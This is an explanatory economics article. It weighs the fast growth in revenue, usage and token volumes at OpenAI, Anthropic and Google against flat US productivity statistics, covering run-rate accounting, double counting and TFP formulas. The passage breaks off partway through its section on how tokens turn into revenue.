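# AI revenue, usage and adoption as evidence of economic impact, compared with productivity statistics

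## What each measure counts and why they are compared

Two kinds of figures describe how far artificial intelligence (AI) has changed the economy, and they are hard to reconcile. Figures on revenue, use and adoption come from AI companies and from surveys of the people and firms that use their products, and all have grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Figures on productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of work and equipment, come from government statisticians. US output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*), which matches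 the average yearly rate since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

Some economists take that ordinary growth rate as a reason to doubt that AI is close to transforming anything. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) wrote that the economy has not borne out the industry's confidence. He thinks the United States would be fortunate to match even the short computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when output per hour grew by about 3% a year. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, wrote in February 2026 that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Eight months later, Apollo's chief economist still found no signs of AI raising productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies,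 Economist Says* (2026).

The opposing view starts from revenue. By You and Bye's account, OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster, and each further quarter of such growth is evidence that AI may not follow the path of earlier technologies. People who hold this view tend to add that productivity figures lag. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls one of the main productivity measures a lagging indicator and recommends watching investment, model performance and adoption in the meantime. But Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who expects large gains, argued in the same month as Slok's note that the take-off was already visible in official data, as Fortune also reported.

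Most of the basic facts are not in dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), all Federal Reserve staff, accept that adoption and AI revenue have grown extremely fast and that the effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. The disagreement is about how the growth relates to the productivity effect.

### From capability to productivity

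A new AI model affects productivity statistics only after several other steps. First, a developer releases a model that can do some piece of work. People and firms begin to use it, and some of them pay. Firms then reorganize their work to produce more, or the same amount in fewer hours, and statisticians eventually record the difference. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) arranges public indicators in roughly this order because earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, tended to follow it.

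| Step | Measure | What it counts | When figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark score | A model's success on a fixed set of test tasks; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score | Usually soon after a model's release |
| Capability | Task horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate | Usually soon after a model's release |
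| Use | Token volume | Tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one) that models read and write | Whenever a company chooses to publish |
| Use | Adoption rate | The share of people, workers or firms that use AI at all in a stated period | Every two weeks for US firms |
| Use | Intensity of use | Hours, tasks, tokens or money per user | Irregularly, from surveys and company data |
| Spending | Run rate, or annualized revenue | Revenue of a recent short period, usually a month, multiplied up to a year | Often within weeks, from companies and the press |
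| Spending | Booked revenue | Revenue in a company's accounts for a past period | Quarterly, for listed companies |
| Productivity | Labour productivity | Output per hour worked, after inflation | About five weeks after a quarter ends, then revised |
| Productivity | Total factor productivity (TFP) | Output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain | Later, since it also needs estimates of capital |

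Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A model with a high benchmark score may still be unable to do the job the benchmark resembles, and a model that can do the job may cost too much to deploy. Soto and colleagues separate the running cost of each query, which outsiders can estimate, from the one-off cost of fitting a model into a firm's systems, which is mostly not possible to estimate from outside.

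AI use can be widespread even when most firms use it little. An adoption rate counts a firm where one employee asked a chatbot one question the same as a firm that has handed whole departments' work to AI agents. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow at most firms, where it mainly meant paying for subscriptions.

Frey questions the next link, between using AI and producing more. The net gain is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent checking the draft, which he calls a verification tax. The gain survives where checking is easy, and Frey cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14%. He contrasts this with a randomized trial in which experienced programmers, working on their own projects, took about 19% longer with AI tools. The trial tested tools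 from early 2025, so its figure is a poor guide to what programmers gain now, but checking time still reduces the gain wherever somebody is responsible for the result. Soto and colleagues also point out that if the delay lies elsewhere in the process, a 10% improvement on one task may add much less than 10% to what the firm sells.

No line in the US national accounts identifies AI, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), by Highfill and Samuels of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US gross domestic product (GDP). Economists must therefore infer AI's part in any growth indirectly, and they could attribute a gain from AI to something else or credit AI with a gain that had other causes. Carollo and colleagues suspect something close to the second error in the recent pickup in US productivity growth, which they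 trace mostly to factors older than generative AI.

Money also flows backwards along this chain. Revenue pays for computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue, a loop that You and Bye describe. Investment in data centres adds to GDP during construction, before anyone uses them to produce anything. The White House calculates that AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, "even before any productivity gains". That estimate may be too high, since much of the equipment comes from abroad and Soto and colleagues find that imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. Either way, a rise in GDP growth during a building boom is poor evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

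One reason productivity data are late is that statisticians need time to produce and revise them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 on 6 August and scheduled the revised one for 3 September. Revisions can be large relative to the original estimates. In the same August release, the Bureau raised its estimate of first-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 0.3% to 0.8%. Government shutdowns can add to the delay. The Productivity Institute noted that a 43-day shutdown held up the figures for the third quarter of 2025 by two months.

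The other delay is economic and lasts years. Many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the White House. Defenders of the fast measures need this longer delay, because the few weeks' wait for a statistical release explains very little. Their argument is hard to test, because during the delay the statistics look the same whether or not large gains are coming. In the note that Fortune quoted, Slok allowed for a "J-curve" but added, "Maybe not." In a J-curve, measured productivity first falls short and later overshoots because firms' early spending on reorganization does not count as output.

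### The productivity formulas

Labour productivity is a simple ratio:

labour productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

"Real" means adjusted for inflation. For the business sector as a whole, output means value added, which is what firms sell minus the goods and services they buy from others and use up in production. These purchases are called intermediate inputs. They include electricity and, for most firms, AI subscriptions. For small changes, labour productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. Between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, real output in US nonfarm business grew by 2.5% a year and hours by 0.4%, which gives the 2.1% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for labour productivity.

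Output per hour can rise simply because workers have more equipment. TFP is an attempt to remove that effect:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's weight × capital growth) − (labour's weight × labour growth)

The weights are the shares of the value of output that go to capital and to labour, and they add up to one. If capital in the example grew by 3% a year and the weights were 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, TFP growth would be 2.5 − 1.2 − 0.24, or about 1.1%. The remaining percentage point of labour productivity growth would come from an increase in capital per hour of work, which economists call capital deepening.

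The distinction between labour productivity and TFP matters for AI because data centres and chips are capital. A country could raise its output per hour by buying a lot of computing equipment while its TFP hardly moved. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that the American gains in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP.

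TFP is calculated by subtraction, so it includes the effects of much besides technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses among the sources of TFP. The formula assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs exactly doubles output. Errors in measuring capital or output also affect TFP.

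In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow, whose 1957 growth model supplies the TFP formula, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). Economists had argued over the remark for more than a decade when *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed the common explanations. One was that computers were still a small share of the capital stock.

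### Value today and transformative capability

Arguments about these measures often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a measure is evidence that AI produces economic value now. The second is whether it is evidence about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

That definition goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which describes AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". It has never been precise. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, written for the grantmaker where Karnofsky coined it, says that in his experience most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The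 Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that even if AI outperformed people in a wide array of jobs, it would be far from obvious what a "comparable" change would mean.

An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, would already call that pace massive. At the high end, the White House cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI does every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year.

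Value today is easier to define, though no measure captures all of it. Revenue records what customers pay, and customers who know what a product is worth to them pay no more than that. The difference between that worth and the price is consumer surplus. Someone willing to pay $50 a month for a chatbot that costs $20 gets a surplus of $30, and for someone on a free plan the entire value is surplus. Revenue leaves out this surplus, so it can understate AI's value, but it can also overstate that value if customers pay for benefits they never receive.

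Revenue is a more indirect guide to transformative capability. You and Bye attribute its growth to two sources: progress, as models become able to do more, and diffusion, as more customers adopt what models can already do. They expect that if progress stopped tomorrow, diffusion would almost certainly keep revenue rising for a while. Revenue could therefore grow fast in a year when capability grew little or not at all. A product could also earn enormous sums from one kind of work, such as programming, without changing most of the economy.

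Productivity figures have the opposite weakness as evidence of AI's present value. They cover the whole economy, so a real gain in one part of it barely changes the average. If AI raised output per hour by 10% at firms that produce 3% of the country's output, national productivity would rise by about 0.3%, less than the bureau's revision to one quarter's annualized growth rate.

Productivity statistics show even less about AI's capabilities, and some of the economists who expect modest growth would agree. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Frey predicts disappointing productivity growth but does not think the technology is weak. History is another reason not to judge capability by the national accounts. Steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official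 statistics, and even then the measured income gains were surprisingly modest, according to an opinion article in Gulf Times.

If an AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, and firms were free to use it, the effect on output figures would be hard to miss for long. Each further year of ordinary productivity growth is therefore evidence against the claim that such an AI is already in use across the economy, but much weaker evidence against the claim that one is a few years away.

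## How AI revenue is counted and how fast it has grown

Anthropic booked $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, but its run rate at the end of December was $9 billion. A run rate is the revenue a company would earn in a full year at its current pace. Most published figures on AI revenue are run rates, because OpenAI is a private company and Anthropic was one until November 2026. Anyone comparing these figures with company accounts or GDP needs to know how much run rates and booked revenue can differ.

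### Run rate and booked revenue

A company that took in $1 billion in January and grew by 20% a month would take in about $7.4 billion in December. Its run rate would then be twelve times December's revenue, or about $89 billion. Its booked revenue for the year, the sum of all twelve months, would be about $40 billion.

The ratio of a company's run rate to its revenue over the past year depends only on how fast it is growing. The ratio is 2.25 at 20% a month, about 1.3 at 5% a month, and 1 for a company that does not grow. Run rates therefore overstate annual revenue most for the fastest-growing companies, and a chart that compares AI companies' run rates with older companies' reported revenue exaggerates the AI companies' size. Run rates are also poor forecasts. The company in the example would book more than $350 billion the next year if it kept growing at the same rate, and $89 billion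 if it stopped growing.

The choice between annualized revenue and revenue from the past twelve months can change how companies rank. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put Anthropic's revenue per employee at roughly $14 million, the highest of any large technology company (*The finances of AI*). Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, divided revenue from the past twelve months by headcount and got $6.6 million, slightly less than the chip maker Nvidia's $7.2 million. Most of the difference between the two Anthropic figures probably comes from Epoch AI using annualized revenue.

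No accounting standard sets the length of the period used to calculate a run rate. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that it can be a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its own. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a year's usage fees projected from recent use. The subscription part is fairly reliable, but the usage part assumes that customers will keep using the product at the recent rate.

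Reporters sometimes confuse annual revenue with run rate. In April 2026 Semafor wrote that OpenAI had tripled its revenue to $21 billion in 2025, and that a run rate of around $25 billion implied growth of 19% in 2026. But OpenAI's run rate was $5 billion at the start of 2025 and $13 billion that August, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). That growth implies revenue of roughly $12 billion for the year, so the $21 billion is almost certainly the run rate at the end of 2025. If so, the 19% was growth over a few months and doesn't suggest that 2026 would be a slow year.

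Anthropic's accounts, public since it filed to sell shares in October 2026, can be used to check whether its run rates were accurate. The company booked $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter, or about $46 billion a year. In late May, a little past the middle of that quarter, it had announced a run rate of $47 billion, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's figures are also consistent. It booked $5.7 billion in the first quarter, or about $23 billion a year, while its run rate rose from about $21 billion to $25 billion. For both companies, the run rate seems to be a fair description of the current pace of revenue, though it is not the same as a year's income.

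### Sales through cloud platforms

Many businesses buy AI models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose cloud platforms they already use, and the platform keeps part of the price. Suppose a customer spends $100 this way and the platform keeps $20. A developer that reports gross revenue records $100 in revenue and a $20 cost, while one that reports net revenue records $80, but the profit is the same.

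Anthropic books revenue gross, before subtracting its cloud partners' share, while OpenAI books it net, so their revenues are not strictly comparable, as You and Bye note. According to Fried, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three big cloud marketplaces. If those marketplaces took a 20% cut, a figure invented for illustration, booking net would lower Anthropic's total by a little under a tenth.

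That is too little to explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, by $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Deducting the platforms' cut would erase that lead only if they kept about 85% of what they sold on Anthropic's behalf. Growth rates are affected even less, provided the share of sales that goes through the platforms stays about the same.

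### Adding up the layers

A larger error comes from adding up the revenues of every AI company. Suppose a firm pays $100 for a programming tool. The tool's maker pays $70 of that to a model developer, the developer pays $40 to a cloud provider, and the cloud provider spends $20 on chips. Together the four companies report $230 in revenue, but the customer spent only $100. Counting only the final sale gives the right total, and so does subtracting what each company paid its supplier from its revenue ($30 + $30 + $20 + $20 = $100). GDP statisticians use the second method for the whole economy.

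AI companies and their suppliers form chains in which one company's spending is another's revenue. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, was Anthropic's largest customer in 2025, and Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud services in the first nine months of that year, according to Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. The newsletter estimates that this was more than Anthropic's entire revenue, so some of Amazon's AI income came from Anthropic's investors rather than from paying users. The overlap has since grown. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Adding the suppliers' revenue to Anthropic's would count much of the same money twice.

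The research group Exponential View has tried to remove the duplicates. You and Bye cite its estimate that the generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, and by late August they put the total at close to $200 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together made up $105 billion of that, a little over half. Every other company that only develops models, including Mistral in France and the Chinese laboratories, had a run rate below $1 billion when You and Bye last had figures.

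China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to an October 2026 report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho that Epoch AI summarizes. On the August figures, that would be around $10 billion a year. Wu and Ho include money that AI brings in indirectly through cloud services and advertising, so most of the total presumably belongs to large diversified companies. Revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because several of the best are free to download and American companies earn money from them. Sacra notes that Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing developer Moonshot, and that the American host Fireworks sells access to Kimi K3.

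### Growth since 2023

OpenAI earned about $28 million in revenue in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT. The table gives run rates since then. Some entries come from subtracting one company's figure from the combined total, and dates within a row can differ by a few weeks.

| Date | OpenAI ($bn) | Anthropic ($bn) | Combined ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | about 0.1 | 2.1 |
| End of 2024 | about 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
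| August 2025 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| End of 2025 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| February 2026 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| Early April 2026 | about 25 | 30 | 55 |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 |
| End of October 2026 | about 50 | 80 (Sacra's estimate) | about 130 |

The two companies' combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Between the start of 2026 and August it grew 3.5-fold, which would be 7.5-fold over a full year. Their growth has therefore sped up for two years running, whereas growth normally slows as large companies get bigger.

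The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a better guide to demand for AI than either company's revenue alone, because customers switch between them. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). A customer who switched from OpenAI to Anthropic contributed to Anthropic's growth and OpenAI's shortfall but did not add to their combined revenue.

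Revenue growth has been uneven. Epoch AI fitted trends to OpenAI's run rate and found that it grew 13.8-fold a year until the end of 2023, then 3.2-fold a year until August 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had also slowed, from about 10-fold a year to 7-fold after July 2025. But Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and by the time the company announced a run rate of $30 billion in April, it had probably overtaken OpenAI, as Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information noted. Epoch AI's central estimate had been that this would happen in August, at $43 billion.

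The companies' own forecasts were no more accurate. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI had budgeted for revenue growth of about 2.2-fold in 2026 and Anthropic for at most 4-fold. Anthropic exceeded its forecast by May and OpenAI by the end of September.

You and Bye consider two readings of the burst and do not choose between them. The first is that it is temporary, and began when coding agents, programs that carry out whole programming tasks by themselves, became good enough around the time Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT, which lifted OpenAI to a run rate of $1 billion within about a year, after which growth settled at 3-fold. On this reading, revenue grows in steps, each following an S-curve of slow start, rapid spread and saturation, and a smooth exponential drawn through the points partly reflects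 when the steps happened to occur. The second reading is that AI is escaping the slowdown that comes to maturing industries. The slower growth of late 2026 fits this less well. It is roughly what one should expect between two steps, or if there were no next step.

### The slowdown in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then about 47% to reach $17 billion in the third. Nolan (2026) reported the figures from the company's amended share prospectus in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

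Quarterly growth compounds, so the yearly growth factor is one plus the quarterly rate, raised to the fourth power. Growth of 47% a quarter multiplies revenue by 1.47⁴, or about 4.7, in a year, and growth of 144% a quarter multiplies it by about 35. Multiplying the quarterly rate by four ignores compounding and badly understates fast growth. It would turn 144% a quarter into 576% a year, a factor of less than 7.

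The table applies this to Anthropic's booked revenue since the start of 2025. Some of the 2025 quarterly figures were calculated by subtraction, using Sacra's totals and the second-quarter figure of $787 million that Fortune (2026) reported from investor documents.

| Quarter | Booked revenue ($bn) | Growth on previous quarter | Yearly multiple at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | | |
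| Q2 2025 | 0.8 | 109% | 19 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 76% | 9.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 48% | 4.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 132% | 29 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 144% | 36 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 47% | 4.6 |

Seen this way, the third quarter looks more like a return to almost exactly the pace of late 2025 than a collapse. Growth had slowed steadily through that year before two extraordinary quarters. The company was eight times larger by the third quarter, so the same percentage growth represented far more money. This pattern fits a single large step better than a steady trend in either direction.

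Year-on-year comparisons hide all of this. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% from a year earlier, but most of that growth had happened months earlier. If Anthropic's sales had stayed at $17 billion in the fourth quarter, they would still have been about 730% higher than a year earlier.

Growth within the third quarter was probably slower than the 47% quarterly figure implies. Quarterly growth compares two averages, and part of the increase came before the end of June. Blodget (2026) made this point in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, before the company published its accounts. How much slower growth was depends on what Anthropic meant by the $65 billion run rate it announced for July. If it meant July's revenue times twelve, then July brought in $5.4 billion, and August and September averaged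 about $5.8 billion each. That implies growth of about 4% a month, or 1.7-fold a year. But You and Bye describe the $65 billion as the level reached by the end of July. If it was the annualized pace at the end of the month, revenue grew about 8% a month over the quarter, or 2.6-fold a year. Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for the end of October fits this second reading better.

Blodget offers several explanations: a slow summer, too little computing power to serve every customer, weaker demand, or customers moving to cheaper Chinese models. The accounts give some support to the second. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term deals in the quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and a company short of customers would have little reason to do that. Price cuts explain only a little. Anthropic estimates that these cuts and contractual discounts reduced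 revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

OpenAI's growth slowed later and more sharply. Its booked revenue rose by 18% in the second quarter, a pace of 1.9-fold a year, and then, according to Landymore, by 50% in the third, or 5-fold a year. At the end of November its run rate was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites. The data vendor TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimates a higher run rate of about $56 billion but a similar trend, with growth of 1.9% between 2 October and 25 November, or about 14% a year.

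The people who spoke to the Journal blamed the flat revenue on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Revenue was already flat in October, though, and OpenAI released the model only in mid-November, so it can't be the only cause. Competition is a likelier cause for the earlier weeks. Forlini mentions Anthropic's hold on business customers, and Google's new Neon model has been taking market share since late November. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing quickly and its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

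Together, the two companies were at about $130 billion at the end of October, up from $105 billion in mid-August. That is growth of around 2.8-fold a year, with a wide margin of error because Sacra's figure is an estimate. It is far below the 7.5-fold growth of the year to August and slightly below the growth of 2024. Two or three months are too few to tell whether the slowdown will last, but Anthropic expects it to. "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates," it told investors in the prospectus.

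### Comparison with earlier fast growers

Specific cases help in judging You and Bye's claim of record growth for companies of this size. The figures below are all booked revenue, and those for the older companies come from their annual reports.

| Company | Period | Revenue before ($bn) | Revenue after ($bn) | Multiple | Multiple in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Year to January 2021 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
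| Moderna | 2021 | 0.8 | 18.5 | 23 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2024 | 27 | 61 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | First nine months of 2026, against the same months of 2025 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 13 | |

Moderna's revenue grew faster in 2021 than Anthropic's has, although it started from under $1 billion and so does not strictly contradict You and Bye. Moderna's case should worry anyone inclined to extrapolate. Its Covid-19 vaccine was worth at least what governments paid for it, but the company's revenue hardly grew in 2022 and fell by nearly two-thirds in 2023, because the need for the vaccine had passed its peak. Zoom had a milder slowdown, with growth falling to single digits within two years after the pandemic brought it several years' worth of customers in one.

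AI revenue growth has lasted longer than either of these and has no single outside event behind it. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic has at least tripled in every year since 2023. You and Bye quote Exponential View's observation that software companies' growth typically spikes and levels off within a year or two of finding a product that customers want. By that standard, the AI companies' growth has already lasted unusually long.

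Nvidia is the closest match in size. It added about $70 billion of revenue in the year to January 2025, comparable to the $75 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic added to their run rate between January and August 2026. But Nvidia is a weak precedent because it grew by selling chips for AI, so its growth was part of the same boom.

### What customers pay for

Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much its customers use its models. According to Sacra, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. A coding agent calls the model many times as it reads, edits and tests a company's code, so a customer's bill can grow quickly without any new users.

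OpenAI relies more on consumers. The Next Web reported that it had 50 million paying subscribers in spring 2026, when its run rate was $25 billion. If each had paid $20 a month, subscriptions would have made up nearly half of that total. OpenAI is also building up advertising and a line of cybersecurity products.

Programming is widely thought to be the largest use behind Anthropic's growth, but its share is hard to establish because the company splits its published revenue by method of payment, which does not separate coding from other work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was close to a $1 billion run rate in October 2025, according to *Inside Anthropic's ambitious 2026 revenue goal*. It reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment site inter.capital, but this was only about an eighth of the company's total run rate at the end of that month. But many programmers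 use Claude through other companies' tools, and Anthropic's accounts record their spending as usage fees from those companies.

Two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, about $550 million apiece, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* ("Anthropic's prospectus tells all"; 程, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The prospectus did not name them, but some investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both programming tools. If the guess is right, resale through two coding products made up about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, not counting Claude Code or sales to firms that bought the models directly for their programmers. Such revenue is strong evidence that software developers find AI worth paying for, but much weaker evidence that people in other occupations, such as accountants or nurses, do.

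### How concentrated the customers are

Anthropic's customer base has broadened since then. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together made up about 25% of revenue over those nine months and about 21% in the third quarter.

Below the top five, revenue is still concentrated among large customers. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each in the year to September. Together they supplied 74% of revenue, averaging about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers averaged around $230, close to the price of a year of a $20 monthly subscription. Fried reports that some 250 customers pay $10 million a year or more.

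Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but this spending was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. Optimists see that small share as room to grow. It also helps explain why a business that adds billions of dollars a month has had so little visible effect on its customers' overall results.

Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Companies define this measure in different ways, but a figure that high implies that most of the revenue growth came from existing customers using more. Adoption rates count users, so they would miss nearly all of that increase.

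Some of the revenue has little to do with ordinary business use. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer queries a model an enormous number of times to train a competing one.

Little of Anthropic's revenue is secure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of the company's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending for several years. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. Conventional software companies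 sell annual or longer subscriptions, so their run rates describe income that is largely under contract. Anthropic's run rate mostly reflects what customers chose to use last month, so it would fall almost at once if they lost interest.

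## What token volumes measure

Companies often cite token totals as evidence of demand. Providers charge usage fees by the token, so these totals are closely related to revenue, but they also include use that nobody pays for. Some totals have grown much faster than revenue. Google said on its *Q3 earnings call* that its monthly token volume rose more than 20-fold in the year to October 2025. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 4.7-fold over 2025.

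### How providers count tokens

Input tokens are the text a model reads, including the user's question, any attached documents and the earlier conversation. Output tokens are the text it writes, and they cost more. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna has a list price of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1 per million output tokens, according to Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), which estimates models' revenue from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to many companies' models.

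Some input is cached, meaning the provider recently processed the same text and kept the result. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) reports that sellers charge 5% to 10% of the normal input price for cached input. Reasoning tokens are the working notes a model writes before it answers. Providers bill them as output, but customers usually can't see them, so the count is hard to check.

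The amount of text in a token varies by model and language. Each model has its own tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, so the same sentence gives different counts on different models. The same text can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

Nor is a token a fixed amount of computing. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from memory, and a single reading serves every request that the chip is handling at that moment. In simplified form, the cost of a token is

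cost per token = W ÷ n + K

where W is the cost of reading the weights, n is the number of requests that share the reading, and K is the cost of reading the request's own context. If W were 100 and K were 1, a token would cost 101 when a request ran alone and 3 when it ran with 49 others. Aun and colleagues prove that no meter can match these costs exactly, add up across requests and ignore what other customers are doing, all at once. In their simulation of a shared service, plain token counts mispriced customers' use by a factor of 7.4.

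### Published totals

Google publishes two token series. One covers all its products, including Search and the Gemini chatbot. The other covers only customers' direct use of its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software call a model. The table converts all figures to a 30-day month.

| Date | What the total covers | Published figure | Trillion tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
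| July 2025 | Google, all products | 980 trillion a month | 980 |
| October 2025 | Google, all products | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 |
| Mid-2026 | Google, all products | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3,200 |
| Q3 2025 | Google, API only | 7 billion a minute | 300 |
| Q4 2025 | Google, API only | 10 billion a minute | 430 |
| Q3 2026 | Google, API only | nearly 32 billion a minute | 1,380 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, API only | 6 billion a minute | 260 |
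| March 2026 | China, national total | 140 trillion a day | 4,200 |

The 3.2 quadrillion figure comes from PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The API figures come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Tunguz's quotation from the following quarter's call, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The latest API figure, published on 28 October 2026, was up 40% in three months and about 4.6-fold in a year.

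In October 2025, the API accounted for a little under a quarter of Google's total token volume, so most of the volume came from Google's own products. A year later, API traffic alone was larger than the October 2025 total. API traffic is better evidence of demand than the total across all products, because API customers generally decide to send each request and pay for it.

Comparisons between companies often mix API totals with totals for all products. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* compares OpenAI's 6 billion API tokens a minute, up 20-fold in two years, with Google's 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. Google's API figure was 7 billion a minute. Some figures also give the wrong time period. Tunguz converts 10 billion tokens a minute to 430 trillion and calls that an annualized rate, but it is the volume for one month.

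China's total comes from its National Data Administration, which put the country's volume at about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. The 1,400-fold rise in roughly two years reflects that low starting point more than the growth rate to expect now.

### How tokens turn into revenue

Revenue from usage fees follows a simple identity:

revenue = paid tokens × average price per token

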